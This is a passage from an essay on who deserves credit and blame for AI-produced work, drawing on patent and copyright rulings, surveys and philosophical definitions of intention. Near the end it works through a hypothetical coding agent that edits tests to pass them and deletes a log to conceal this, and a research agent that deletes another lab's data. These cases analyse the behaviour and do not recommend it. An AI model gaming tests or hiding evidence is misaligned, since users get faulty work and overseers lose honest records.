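In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Harris answers Gowers by arguing that reasoning alone can't settle who counts as an author, because "author" is a social category. He calls deciding who belongs in it political, meaning that it expresses a community's values. He supports human-only authorship and thinks mathematicians will have to decide the matter as they decide other political questions.

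His best evidence comes from particle physics. In 1988 the team building a detector at Stanford decided to name every physicist in the collaboration as an author of its physics papers, and to list the engineers on the first paper too. In 1994 a team at Fermilab, near Chicago, required authors to spend 12 hours a week on a range of tasks for the experiment, a number that can't be deduced from the nature of authorship.

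Harris is right that a community can choose what its list of authors means, but that choice doesn't affect where an idea came from. If one physicist spotted a signal that everyone else had missed, that remains true however many names are on the paper. The long list doesn't mislead other physicists, because they know it doesn't mean everyone had the idea.

OpenAI's complaint about misrepresentation therefore depends on what readers take an author's name to mean. Putting a human name on a proof that Astra found would be misleading if readers think the name shows who found the proof, but honest if they think it shows who will answer for it. Mathematicians have usually meant both, and until recently the distinction made little difference.

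Harris adds that only something that intends to be an author should be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he says, the blocks wouldn't be its author. That is true, but the blocks couldn't do it again, which was also the problem with the spilled paint. His condition doesn't work for discovery either, since someone who proves a theorem for her own amusement and never means to show it to anyone has still found a proof.

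He has a stronger point about responsibility. After a tank at Bhopal leaked poisonous gas, courts spent decades on who was responsible for the deaths, and nobody suggested blaming the tank. But any explanation of what happened still has to mention the tank, because the gas came from it.

### Where to report what the machine did

If only people can be authors, and authorship is the main way to get credit, researchers have a reason not to disclose what a machine contributed. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, thinks this is already happening. He cites an analysis of 950,000 papers which estimated that researchers had used AI in 9–16% of them, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. In a survey of 416 researchers, the figures were 37% for use and 14% for disclosure.

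Caparelli Piochi agrees that an AI system shouldn't be an author, since it can't testify in a misconduct inquiry or reply to critics. But he thinks simply refusing it authorship leaves a gap, and proposes four levels of contribution, each with its own form of recognition.

| Level | What the system does | How the paper reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out a computation that people have specified | A citation, or a mention in the methods section |
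| 2. Assistant | Suggests options, and a person decides | An acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | A structured statement of the AI's contribution |
| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from beginning to end and supplies the core findings | A compulsory section on the AI contributor, plus a statement by the people accountable |

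At the top two levels, named people would take responsibility for specific parts of the work. If they can't explain the system's reasoning, they would be responsible for how they tested its results and for the decision to publish.

This would provide a place to record a result's origin truthfully, but the levels combine things that can vary separately. Caparelli Piochi says that autonomy, intellectual contribution and opacity increase together. His example of a level 1 tool is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but its reasoning is already very hard to follow. In the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, the model supplied the core argument, as at level 4, but people gave it the problem, so it didn't do the research from beginning to end.

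A plain description of the program's contribution may work better than a numbered level. The paper on Price's problem lists only human authors but reports that its method came from the output of GPT-5.4 Pro. That is more informative than "level 3", although the paper could also have said who chose the problem and who repaired the argument.

Caparelli Piochi also considers the case of an AI discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. He would name people as the authors, just as prizes go to the scientists who built a telescope and not to the telescope. But scientists usually build or point a telescope to look for something. The engineers who trained Astra didn't aim it at sphere packing, so by his comparison they have a weaker claim than those scientists.

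Journals' rules on disclosing AI use are still changing, and not all are getting stricter. ACM used to require authors to disclose AI-generated text. Its newer policy, which the computing education conference SIGCSE TS quotes in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, no longer requires them to disclose AI help with writing. Authors must still describe in detail any AI they used in the research itself. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE recommends retracting papers that conceal AI involvement.

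*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), by a chair of an ACM conference, argues that disclosing the use of AI in research will soon be about as informative as saying "software was used". It recommends logs of prompts, failed runs, discarded results and code changes instead. Such logs would be far better evidence of who contributed what. The post ends by disclosing that an AI wrote most of it and that the chair takes full responsibility for it. He is its author if authorship means being answerable for the text.

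### The inventor that wasn't a person

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years trying to persuade officials to name a machine as an inventor. In 2018 he filed two British patent applications, for a food container and an emergency light. He said the inventor was DABUS, an AI system he had built, and claimed the right to the patents because he owned DABUS.

Thaler lost, first at the patent office and finally in the UK Supreme Court, in *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). The court held unanimously that under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a natural person. It relied partly on an earlier case in which Lord Hoffmann had described the inventor as the person who came up with the inventive concept. Inventorship in patent law therefore depends on who had the idea, but only a human being can qualify.

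The judges took Thaler's account of the facts as given, without investigating whether DABUS had come up with anything, and said that the case wasn't about whether machine-made advances ought to be patentable. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, said that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention". This makes more sense as a statement about the Act, under which only a person can devise an invention, than as a finding about what DABUS did, since nobody had tested that.

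Thaler also argued that owning the machine gave him its inventions, much as owning an apple tree gives someone the apples. The court replied that an invention isn't a physical thing like an apple, and that the Act lists everyone who can claim a patent. The list doesn't include the owner of a machine that invents. So when the court refused the rights to DABUS, Thaler didn't get them either, even though he had built and owned it.

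Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* notes a remark in the judgment that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS his tool. A less scrupulous applicant with the same machine could have done so. As with authorship in journals, a rule meant to keep people responsible can reward them for saying less about the machine.

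In 2024, Germany's highest civil court agreed that only a person can be an inventor, but it allowed Thaler to name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. In 2021, South Africa had granted him a patent that named DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent.

In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Stephen Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022. American patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The court said it did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", meaning the nature of invention and any rights AI systems might have. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023.

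In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions that a person and an AI system work on together. Someone who built or trained a system to get a particular solution to a specific problem could be an inventor if that work contributed significantly to the invention. Owning or overseeing the system wasn't enough on its own. By this test, an engineer who had trained a program to design one kind of antenna might qualify, but the engineers who built a general-purpose model usually wouldn't.

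The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or databases, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention. To conceive it, a person must form in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

It is hard to say who conceived NASA's bent-wire antenna, because the engineers didn't know its shape until the program produced it. We could say that they conceived it when they saw the shape and understood that it would work, but then a person can conceive an invention by reading a printout, which is an odd use of the word. If nobody conceived it, it has no inventor and nobody can patent it. Calling the program a tool doesn't settle whether the engineers conceived the antenna.

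### The picture and the prompt

In 2019 Thaler also tried to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine", named the machine as its sole author and listed himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused to register it.

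In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It pointed out that copyright law treats an author as someone who can own property, has a lifetime used to set the copyright term, and may leave a widow or widower. These are good reasons to think Congress meant human beings, but they have nothing to do with who made creative choices such as the colours.

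By then Thaler was also arguing that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office something different, so it never decided whether building a machine can make someone the author of its pictures.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This left the appeals court's decision in place but didn't affirm it. Thaler had asked the court whether works made by an AI system "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" can have copyright (Artificial Inventor Project, *Thaler v Perlmutter*). A win for Thaler wouldn't have settled who had made the picture.

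Most people who use image generators contribute at least a prompt. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. The Office tested a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, so the generator filled in both, and it also added a human hand that wasn't in the prompt.

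Writing more prompts doesn't necessarily give someone copyright in an AI-generated image. In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register an image by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts, because he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts the generator had made. The office compares repeated prompting to rolling dice until a good number comes up. People can still have copyright in what they add themselves, such as a drawing they feed into the system, their changes to the output or the way they arrange several images.

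Some supporters of protection had compared prompting to Pollock's drip paintings, since he couldn't predict exactly where the paint would land. The office replied that control matters more than prediction. Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and physically carried out these choices. The same difference separates the watercolour painter who tilts the paper from Price, who sent his prompt and waited. But someone who revises an image 624 times is doing more than waiting, and it's hard to say when choosing among results becomes controlling them.

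In 2023, however, the Beijing Internet Court decided that a man named Li was the author of a picture of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court reasoned that he had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them after seeing the first results, and that these choices reflected his own judgement. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70, because a blogger had used the picture without permission.

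The court also held that the people who built Stable Diffusion had made a tool and weren't the picture's authors, because they hadn't intended to make the picture or decided what it would look like. The reason for not crediting OpenAI's engineers with a particular proof is similar.

The American office and the Chinese court both knew that a person had written instructions and that the software had filled in the rest. They disagreed about how much of the picture a person has to decide before the law should reward him for it.

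### When the law picks an author

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 explicitly covers computer-generated works that have no human author. Under the Act, the author of such a work "shall be taken to be" the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The phrase "taken to be" implies that this person isn't the author in the ordinary sense, but is treated as the author so that the work can have an owner. The copyright normally lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made.

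In 2006 the High Court held that the programmer of an arcade pool game, who had also designed its graphics and rules, had made the arrangements necessary to create the images on its screen. The player had not, even though his shots determined which images appeared. The judge, David Kitchin, later wrote the DABUS judgment as Lord Kitchin.

The programmer of the pool game had drawn the balls and the cue and set how they could appear together, so his claim was as strong as Cohen's claim to AARON's drawings. It is much less clear who makes the arrangements for a picture from a general image generator. The company trained the system and the user asked for that picture, but the Act doesn't say which of these counts as making the arrangements.

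In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on whether to keep the provision, clarify it or repeal it. If it were repealed, a picture with no human author would probably have no copyright owner, although the way the picture was made would be the same.

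## How are credit and blame shared when nobody foresaw the result?

Courts and journals can settle who counts as an author by making a rule, but most people have to judge each case themselves. Psychologists have begun to study how people make these judgments.

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, over 40 times its estimate. The auction house credited the program, saying that the picture was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, a group of artists in Paris who had selected, printed and marketed the picture. They had apparently made it with lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, who got nothing. The program had been trained on portraits by painters who were long dead.

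*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on the case. Participants read about an AI-made picture that either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine. They then rated the responsibility of the AI, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, the artist who trained it, the curator who chose the picture, and the crowd who made the training images.

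In the first experiment, participants said how human-like the AI seemed. Those above the group's midpoint gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. That is only a correlation, so the second experiment varied how the AI was described. Judging by its statistics, it had about 320 participants. Some read about a tool that an artist used, and others read about an AI artist that acted on its own.

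When the second description made the program sound more independent, participants assigned less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who programmed it. The same shift appeared when they divided about $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved. The artist in the story also trained the program, so the roles of user and programmer weren't fully separate. Under both descriptions, the artist still ranked first, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

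Epstein and his colleagues warn that their two stories differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it. A participant who reads that an AI makes its own decisions has good reason to think the artist did less. To test whether wording alone can shift credit, researchers would have to describe the same actions in both ways.

### The Lovelace effect

In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson (2024) use that term for situations in which users perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative. They contrast it with Lovelace's objection, which is about what computers can do. Using the art-generating system AICAN as their case, they argue that the effect can come from the technology or from the setting in which people encounter it. An auction room is a good setting for the effect, as was the loading screen that Mumford and Ventura put in front of their stored analogies.

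Natale and Henrickson want research on computer creativity to pay more attention to what users perceive and less to what computers can do. That makes sense for studying audiences, but users' perceptions don't show where an idea came from. Mumford and Ventura's program, for example, got the most credit when a person behind a partition was typing all its answers.

UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* summarises a survey in which people's willingness to call a human the author changed when they learned more about how a text was produced. Many remained unsure whether an AI system could be an author.

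### Help from a person and help from a program

In the portrait experiments, the program's human-like qualities affected how people divided responsibility. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues instead held the human's work fixed and varied the helper in *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2025). They asked 602 people to consider someone who writes a short novel with low, medium or high assistance from either a person or an AI.

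The amount of help a writer received affected how much participants saw the writer as the novel's author and creator, and how responsible they held the writer for it. Whether the help came from a person or an AI did not affect these judgments, but participants gave human assistants more recognition than an AI that had given the same support.

Together, these results suggest that some of the credit disappears when the help comes from an AI. A writer who gets a lot of help loses as much credit with an AI as with a human assistant, but the AI gains less than the human would. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so participants weren't making an arithmetic mistake. They may have thought that nobody deserves recognition for some of the work on an AI-assisted novel.

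They also thought it more important to disclose help from a person than from an AI. One possible reason is that only a person is cheated when their help is hidden. Another is habit. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, note that standards for crediting human co-writers are well established, whereas requirements for crediting AI are new and often simplistic.

Writers may themselves feel a loss when a program helps them. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025) gave 225 university students a creative writing task to do with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it produced more creative work with less effort, but valued and enjoyed the task less.

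### Little credit and full blame

If an AI-assisted text is full of dangerous mistakes, we usually still blame the user, even if the program wrote most of it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that we are right to. We can deserve blame for harm we never intended if we were reckless or negligent, but we deserve credit for something good only if we put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text after a glance may therefore deserve little credit if it is good and a great deal of blame if it is bad.

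We judge people the same way when no AI is involved, though it can seem unfair that the user gets blame for bad results but little credit for good ones. If you buy a cake for a party, you get little credit for how it tastes. If you know that a guest is allergic to nuts and you don't read the label, you are to blame when she falls ill. These judgements don't conflict, because one is about baking and the other is about taking care of a guest.

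Generative AI seems to leave the bar for earning credit where it was, although Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that it "elevates" the bar. The user still needs effort, talent or sacrifice to earn credit, but AI makes it much easier to get a good result without any of them.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore in the summer of 2023, and kept 1,802 of them after checks on attention and understanding. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin has either written the post without AI, using information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be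 either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

The table gives the change in Robin's average rating compared with writing by hand. Changes in brackets are not statistically significant. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison there.

| | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
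| Credit, model trained on Robin's writing | (−4.2) | (−7.2) | (−6.7) |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | (+5.5) | (−3.1) |
| Blame, model trained on Robin's writing | +13.2 | (+2.7) | (+2.2) |

In all three countries, participants gave Robin less credit when Robin used a standard model, but no less blame. This fits the theory well, although even without AI, participants blamed Robin more for the bad post than they credited Robin for the good one. Earp and his colleagues caution that credit and blame were measured on different scales, so 60 points of one may not equal 60 points of the other. If the two scales are comparable, AI widened a gap that already existed.

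The British participants went further than the theory and blamed Robin more for using AI at all. Robin skims the post in every version, so the extra blame can't be for skimming. Perhaps they thought it careless to rely on a program known for making things up, but we can't tell from the data.

Robin's skimming also helps to show that low credit and high blame can be consistent. Robin should have read the post properly, and so deserves more blame if it is false. The same carelessness reduces the credit Robin deserves if the post is useful, because Robin hardly knew that it was and its usefulness was partly luck.

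It would be inconsistent, however, to blame people for failing to check an AI's work but give them no credit for checking it well. Barreto, Lichtman and Tao earned credit because they saw what was good in the proof that Price's prompt produced and put it in order. The survey didn't include a version of Robin who spends a day verifying the post and removes the bad parts. If participants gave that Robin no more credit than the one who skims, their judgements would be much harder to defend.

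In the UK and the US, Robin got most of the credit back when the model had learned from Robin's own writing. Participants in Singapore also gave Robin more credit for using this model than the standard one, but in China the difference was not statistically significant. A participant from Singapore explained that the output was then based on Robin's work and "not statistically derived from the masses". Her reasoning is sensible, but it has an implication she may not have intended: if earlier writing earns Robin credit for what the model produces, the masses should get some credit for what a standard model produces. Participants in the portrait study did give the crowd a share, though it was the smallest.

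### The responsibility gap and the achievement gap

Robin could at least have read the post, but with some machines, even a careful person may be unable to foresee the harm. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the things a learning machine does.

He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so accepts responsibility by switching it on. If a flaw makes the machine do something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

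A learning machine can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at great cost. In another, a robot dog learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. The owners didn't tell the dog to gallop, and the manufacturer didn't program it to. The learning procedure wasn't necessarily faulty either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

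The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe a similar gap for praise. They judge how great an achievement is by the value of the result, how far the person brought it about other than by luck, how much effort or commitment she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. Automation tends to reduce the worker's effort and weaken her connection to the result. A workplace may then produce more good things while its workers achieve less, which they call an achievement gap.

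They give AlphaGo as an example. Its programmers didn't work out its strategies, so they weren't responsible in any meaningful sense for its particular winning moves. That is plausible, though building AlphaGo was itself an achievement, as building Deep Blue was. The loss fell more clearly on Lee Sedol, who retired in November 2019 because he felt he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player.

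The two gaps matter for different reasons. If nobody answers for the child's injury, no one has to explain to her parents what happened or make it less likely to happen again. Leaving a good move uncredited doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, because it may be that no person thought of it. Danaher and Nyholm worry instead that people will have less of the sense of achievement their work used to give them.

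### Answering for a risk

The main reply to Matthias is that we can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Someone who lets a nervous dog loose at a children's party can be blamed if it bites a child, even if they didn't know which child it would bite. Similarly, a company that sells a robot that changes its own way of walking can foresee that the robot might run into somebody, even if no one there has thought that it might gallop. We can blame the company if it didn't limit the robot's speed or test it around children.

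Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls that a different point, but it covers most of what we want from the manufacturer, since we never thought anyone there had decided to strand the executive.

A harder case is one in which everybody took proper care. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that he is answerable to the parents, meaning he owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against is answerable for it, even if they did their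 duty perfectly.

If the lorry drives itself, several people may meet this condition. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for situations it couldn't handle, designers decided how it would alert the people inside, and somebody chose to use the lorry. Kiener thinks there is an abundance of responsible people here rather than a gap. The electrician who wired the factory isn't one of them, because guarding against road accidents wasn't part of her job.

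Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this as a genuine kind of moral responsibility. Some say the unlucky driver isn't answerable, since he has no reason to act differently next time. That objection is weaker for a company with a thousand identical lorries on the road, which can find out what went wrong in one and change the rest. A bigger problem is that each answerable person can blame the others. Kiener accepts that having so many answerable people is difficult to deal with in practice. One remedy is for somebody to agree beforehand to answer for the whole system, as authors do for a paper.

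This reply deals with much of the responsibility gap but not the achievement gap. A duty of care covers kinds of outcome, so drivers must guard against collisions, including ones nobody has imagined. But an idea is a particular thing, and hoping for something of the kind isn't the same as having it, as with Price's proof. When nobody foresaw a result, that is often a poor excuse for a harm but a good reason not to claim an idea.

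### "The system did it" and "it is only a tool"

Suppose a company lets an AI agent look for new medicines overnight. On Monday night the agent finds an antibiotic that no one had thought of. On Tuesday night, with the same instructions and supervision, it deletes another laboratory's data. The company has to say who deserves credit for the antibiotic and who is to blame for the deletion.

The company could say "the system did it" about both the antibiotic and the deletion, and that would accurately describe where each came from. But it wouldn't excuse the deletion, because the company gave the agent access to things it could destroy and had a duty to guard against that.

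The company could instead call the agent a tool in both cases, the lost data and the antibiotic. That would be right for the lost data if the company means that it will answer for what its equipment does. But it would claim too much for the antibiotic if calling the agent a tool implied that the company's chemists had thought of the drug. They can take credit for choosing the problem, setting up the search and recognising a good result, as NASA's engineers could for their antenna.

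A company sounds most suspicious when it says "the system did it" and later says "it is only a tool". Whether we can accept this depends on what it means by the second remark. If it means that the company is responsible, the two remarks are consistent. OpenAI took this position on its mathematical results in August, when it said that the system had found the arguments and that its staff would answer for them. If the company means that the customer using the system is to blame, the defence usually fails. It is much less reasonable to expect a customer to control something that, by the company's own account, comes up with ideas no one has had than to expect her to control a hammer. She may still share the blame if she ignored clear warnings.

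A company might say "we discovered it, using a tool" when its AI agent produces a good result, and "the system acted on its own" when the agent produces a bad one. It can defend saying both only if its control differed between the two cases, for example because its chemists suggested the decisive step in the first and an intruder took over the agent in the second. It would need records to show that.

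These verdicts rest on the principle that how a result turned out can't change who did what. Once we have settled who did what, we can apply different standards to credit and blame, because having an idea is different from guarding against a harm. We can test a company's account by keeping its description of Monday night and replacing the antibiotic with the deleted data. If the company would no longer accept the description, it was choosing its words to suit the outcome.

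In the second portrait experiment, describing the AI as an agent moved responsibility from the artist to the technologist, and there was no clear sign that the effect depended on whether the picture had made a fortune or led to a fine. If people react the same way outside the art world, "the system did it" is a better excuse for the customer who deployed a program than for the company that built it. We should then expect the customer to describe the program as an agent after an accident, and the developer to describe it as a tool.

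## Does finding a solution show that the program intended it?

A customer who calls a program an agent after an accident is hinting that the program meant to do what it did. People hint at the same thing after a success, when they say that a model was determined to crack a problem. Suppose an AI agent gets some software to pass its tests in a way that nobody had thought of. We could make four claims about the agent:

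1. It originated the solution, so what is new in the solution came from the agent.
2. It was goal-directed, so it would have reached the outcome even if the circumstances had been somewhat different.
3. It intended the outcome, so it acted in order to bring the outcome about.
4. It was conscious of intending the outcome.

Each claim in this list needs its own evidence. It is easy to infer a purpose because the solution looks clever, and then to infer a mind because a purpose seems to need one.

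A process can produce something new without being goal-directed. Evolution produced eyes, but it doesn't preserve them under all conditions. Several kinds of fish lost theirs after settling in dark caves.

Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require intention. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whether somebody opens a window or lights a fire, but few people think it has intentions. People also don't intend everything they reliably bring about. A commuter wears down her tyres whichever roads she takes to work, but she doesn't drive in order to wear them down.

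Whether an intention has to be conscious is more controversial. A driver who is deep in conversation may steer to avoid a pothole and not remember doing so a moment later. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who do something intentionally at least know that they are doing it. Donald Davidson replied with the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. These examples show that the two claims have to be treated separately, but because they involve conscious people, they don't show that something with no consciousness at all could have intentions.

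### Playing against a chess computer

We could judge whether a program has intentions by whether treating it as if it did helps us predict what it will do. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, we would trace the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, we would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope is the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals and information, working out the most rational move, and expecting the computer to make it.

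Dennett calls anything we can predict in this way an intentional system. He thinks it is misplaced to worry whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because we would make the same prediction whatever we called them. He also leaves consciousness aside. He writes that the choice of stance is "pragmatic", and that anyone who refuses to take the intentional stance toward the computer can accept losing to it at chess.

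One objection to Dennett's view is that it makes intention a matter of convenience. Kasparov, playing against Deep Blue, had good reason to ask what it was trying to do, while an engineer repairing the machine would think about its circuits. Dennett says we can switch between these stances without contradicting ourselves. But if a machine's intentions depend on what the observer needs to predict, two observers who disagree about whether it meant to do something may not have a real disagreement.

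Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, calls Dennett an instrumentalist, meaning that he treats beliefs and desires as useful devices for making predictions. Stich points out that taking the intentional stance toward a system commits us to almost nothing about how it works inside. He discusses Dennett's example of a woman named Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth has internal processes that closely model Mary's, while Sally behaves like Ruth but uses a different method of computation. From the intentional stance, we can't tell the three apart.

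Whether a program intended its solution doesn't matter if we only want to predict what it will do next, but it does if we want to know where the solution came from. Mumford and Ventura's program fetched analogies that a person had written, but from the outside it could look as if it composed its own.

Dennett later described beliefs as patterns in behaviour that an observer can recognise. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) contrasts this "mild realism" with the stronger view that beliefs are internal states that cause actions, and argues that we don't have sufficient reason to accept the latter. Mild realism partly answers the objection that we attribute beliefs merely because it is convenient. If Kasparov had assumed that Deep Blue was trying to lose, he would have predicted its moves badly, even if he found the assumption convenient.

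But the same behaviour can fit more than one pattern. If a dog runs to the kitchen every evening at six, when its owner and its dinner are both there, we can't tell which it is running to. We could find out by moving the dinner to the hall.

### What would make the action pointless?

Computer scientists have turned this idea into definitions of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word: intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and doing one thing with the intention of bringing about another. The computer scientists' definitions are about the third.

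Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. So she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Their definition builds on an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The idea behind both is that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would remove its reason for acting as it did. If the agent chose action a, and O is the outcome, the main condition is

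value of a ≤ value of the best alternative, with O guaranteed

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the software passes its tests. It can edit the tests so that they pass, attempt a real fix, or do nothing. Editing the tests has an effort penalty of 0.1, while attempting a real fix has a penalty of 0.3 and works 40% of the time. Editing the tests also deletes a log, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on the log.

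| Option | Value as things are | If the tests will pass anyway | If the log will disappear anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attempt a real fix | 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The agent edits the tests. If the tests were going to pass anyway, doing nothing would be worth 1.0, more than editing, so the agent intended the tests to pass. If the log were going to disappear anyway, editing would still be the best option, so the agent didn't intend to delete the log.

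The definitions count as intended only the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would change the agent's choice. The agent would do nothing if we guaranteed both that the tests pass and that the log is deleted, but guaranteeing that the tests pass is enough by itself, so the deletion doesn't count as intended.

The agent also intended to alter the tests, as a means of getting them to pass. If a colleague had already made the same edits, the tests would pass and the agent would do nothing. But the agent didn't intend to let its user down, because editing the tests would still be its best option even if the user were going to end up with faulty software anyway. A saboteur would intend that outcome, since faulty software would be the purpose of the edit.

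A small change to the example makes the deletion intentional. Suppose deleting the log is a separate step that carries a penalty of 0.05, and the agent will lose its reward if the log survives, because somebody will read it. Editing the tests and deleting the log is worth 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.85, while editing the tests and leaving the log is worth −0.1. If the log were going to disappear anyway, the agent could skip the deletion and get 0.9. So this agent deletes the log on purpose, to hide what it did. An investigator would find altered tests and a missing log in both this example and the original.

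Everyday speech is less tidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article discusses a man who earns his living by pumping water into a house, and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He doesn't intend to harm the people inside, but we would say that he poisons them intentionally. Similarly, if the first coding agent knew that its edit would delete the log, we might say it deleted the log intentionally, though that wasn't why it made the edit. (Nor would the lack of intention excuse a company that had a duty to protect the log.)

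### Compared with what?

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another that pays the same and pleases his parents. If we compare his choice with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If we compare it with the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

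The coding agent's intentions vary in the same way. Suppose we compare editing the tests with just one alternative, attempting a real fix. Even if the fix were guaranteed to pass the tests, the agent would still edit them, because the fix would be worth 0.7 and editing is worth 0.9. To change its choice, we would also have to lower the penalty for the effort of the fix to 0.1. By this comparison, the agent intended both to pass the tests and to save itself some work. We would say much the same about a student who copies an essay, intending both to hand one in and to avoid writing it.

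Whether someone intended an outcome also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a man can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it will hit and kill someone, and the collision will stop it. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, he intends the death if we treat the collision and the death as one event, but only the collision if we treat them as separate, since the collision alone stops the trolley. They accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

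The charge of convenience still partly applies to the definitions, but they leave much less to the observer than Dennett's stance does. Two people who agree on the agent's options, beliefs and preferences, and on how to separate the outcomes, will get the same answer, so if their answers differ, they can look for the assumption they don't share.

Ward and colleagues also correct a mistake in the earlier definition. They describe an algorithm that picks videos and does better the longer people watch. Its best possible outcome is that a viewer falls asleep with the app running, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, even though it can't make that happen. Ward and colleagues allow an agent to intend only what it believes it can affect. This seems right for discoveries, too. If a stranger sends a mathematician the proof she was hoping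 for, the mathematician didn't intentionally bring that about.

### Testing a program without knowing what it values

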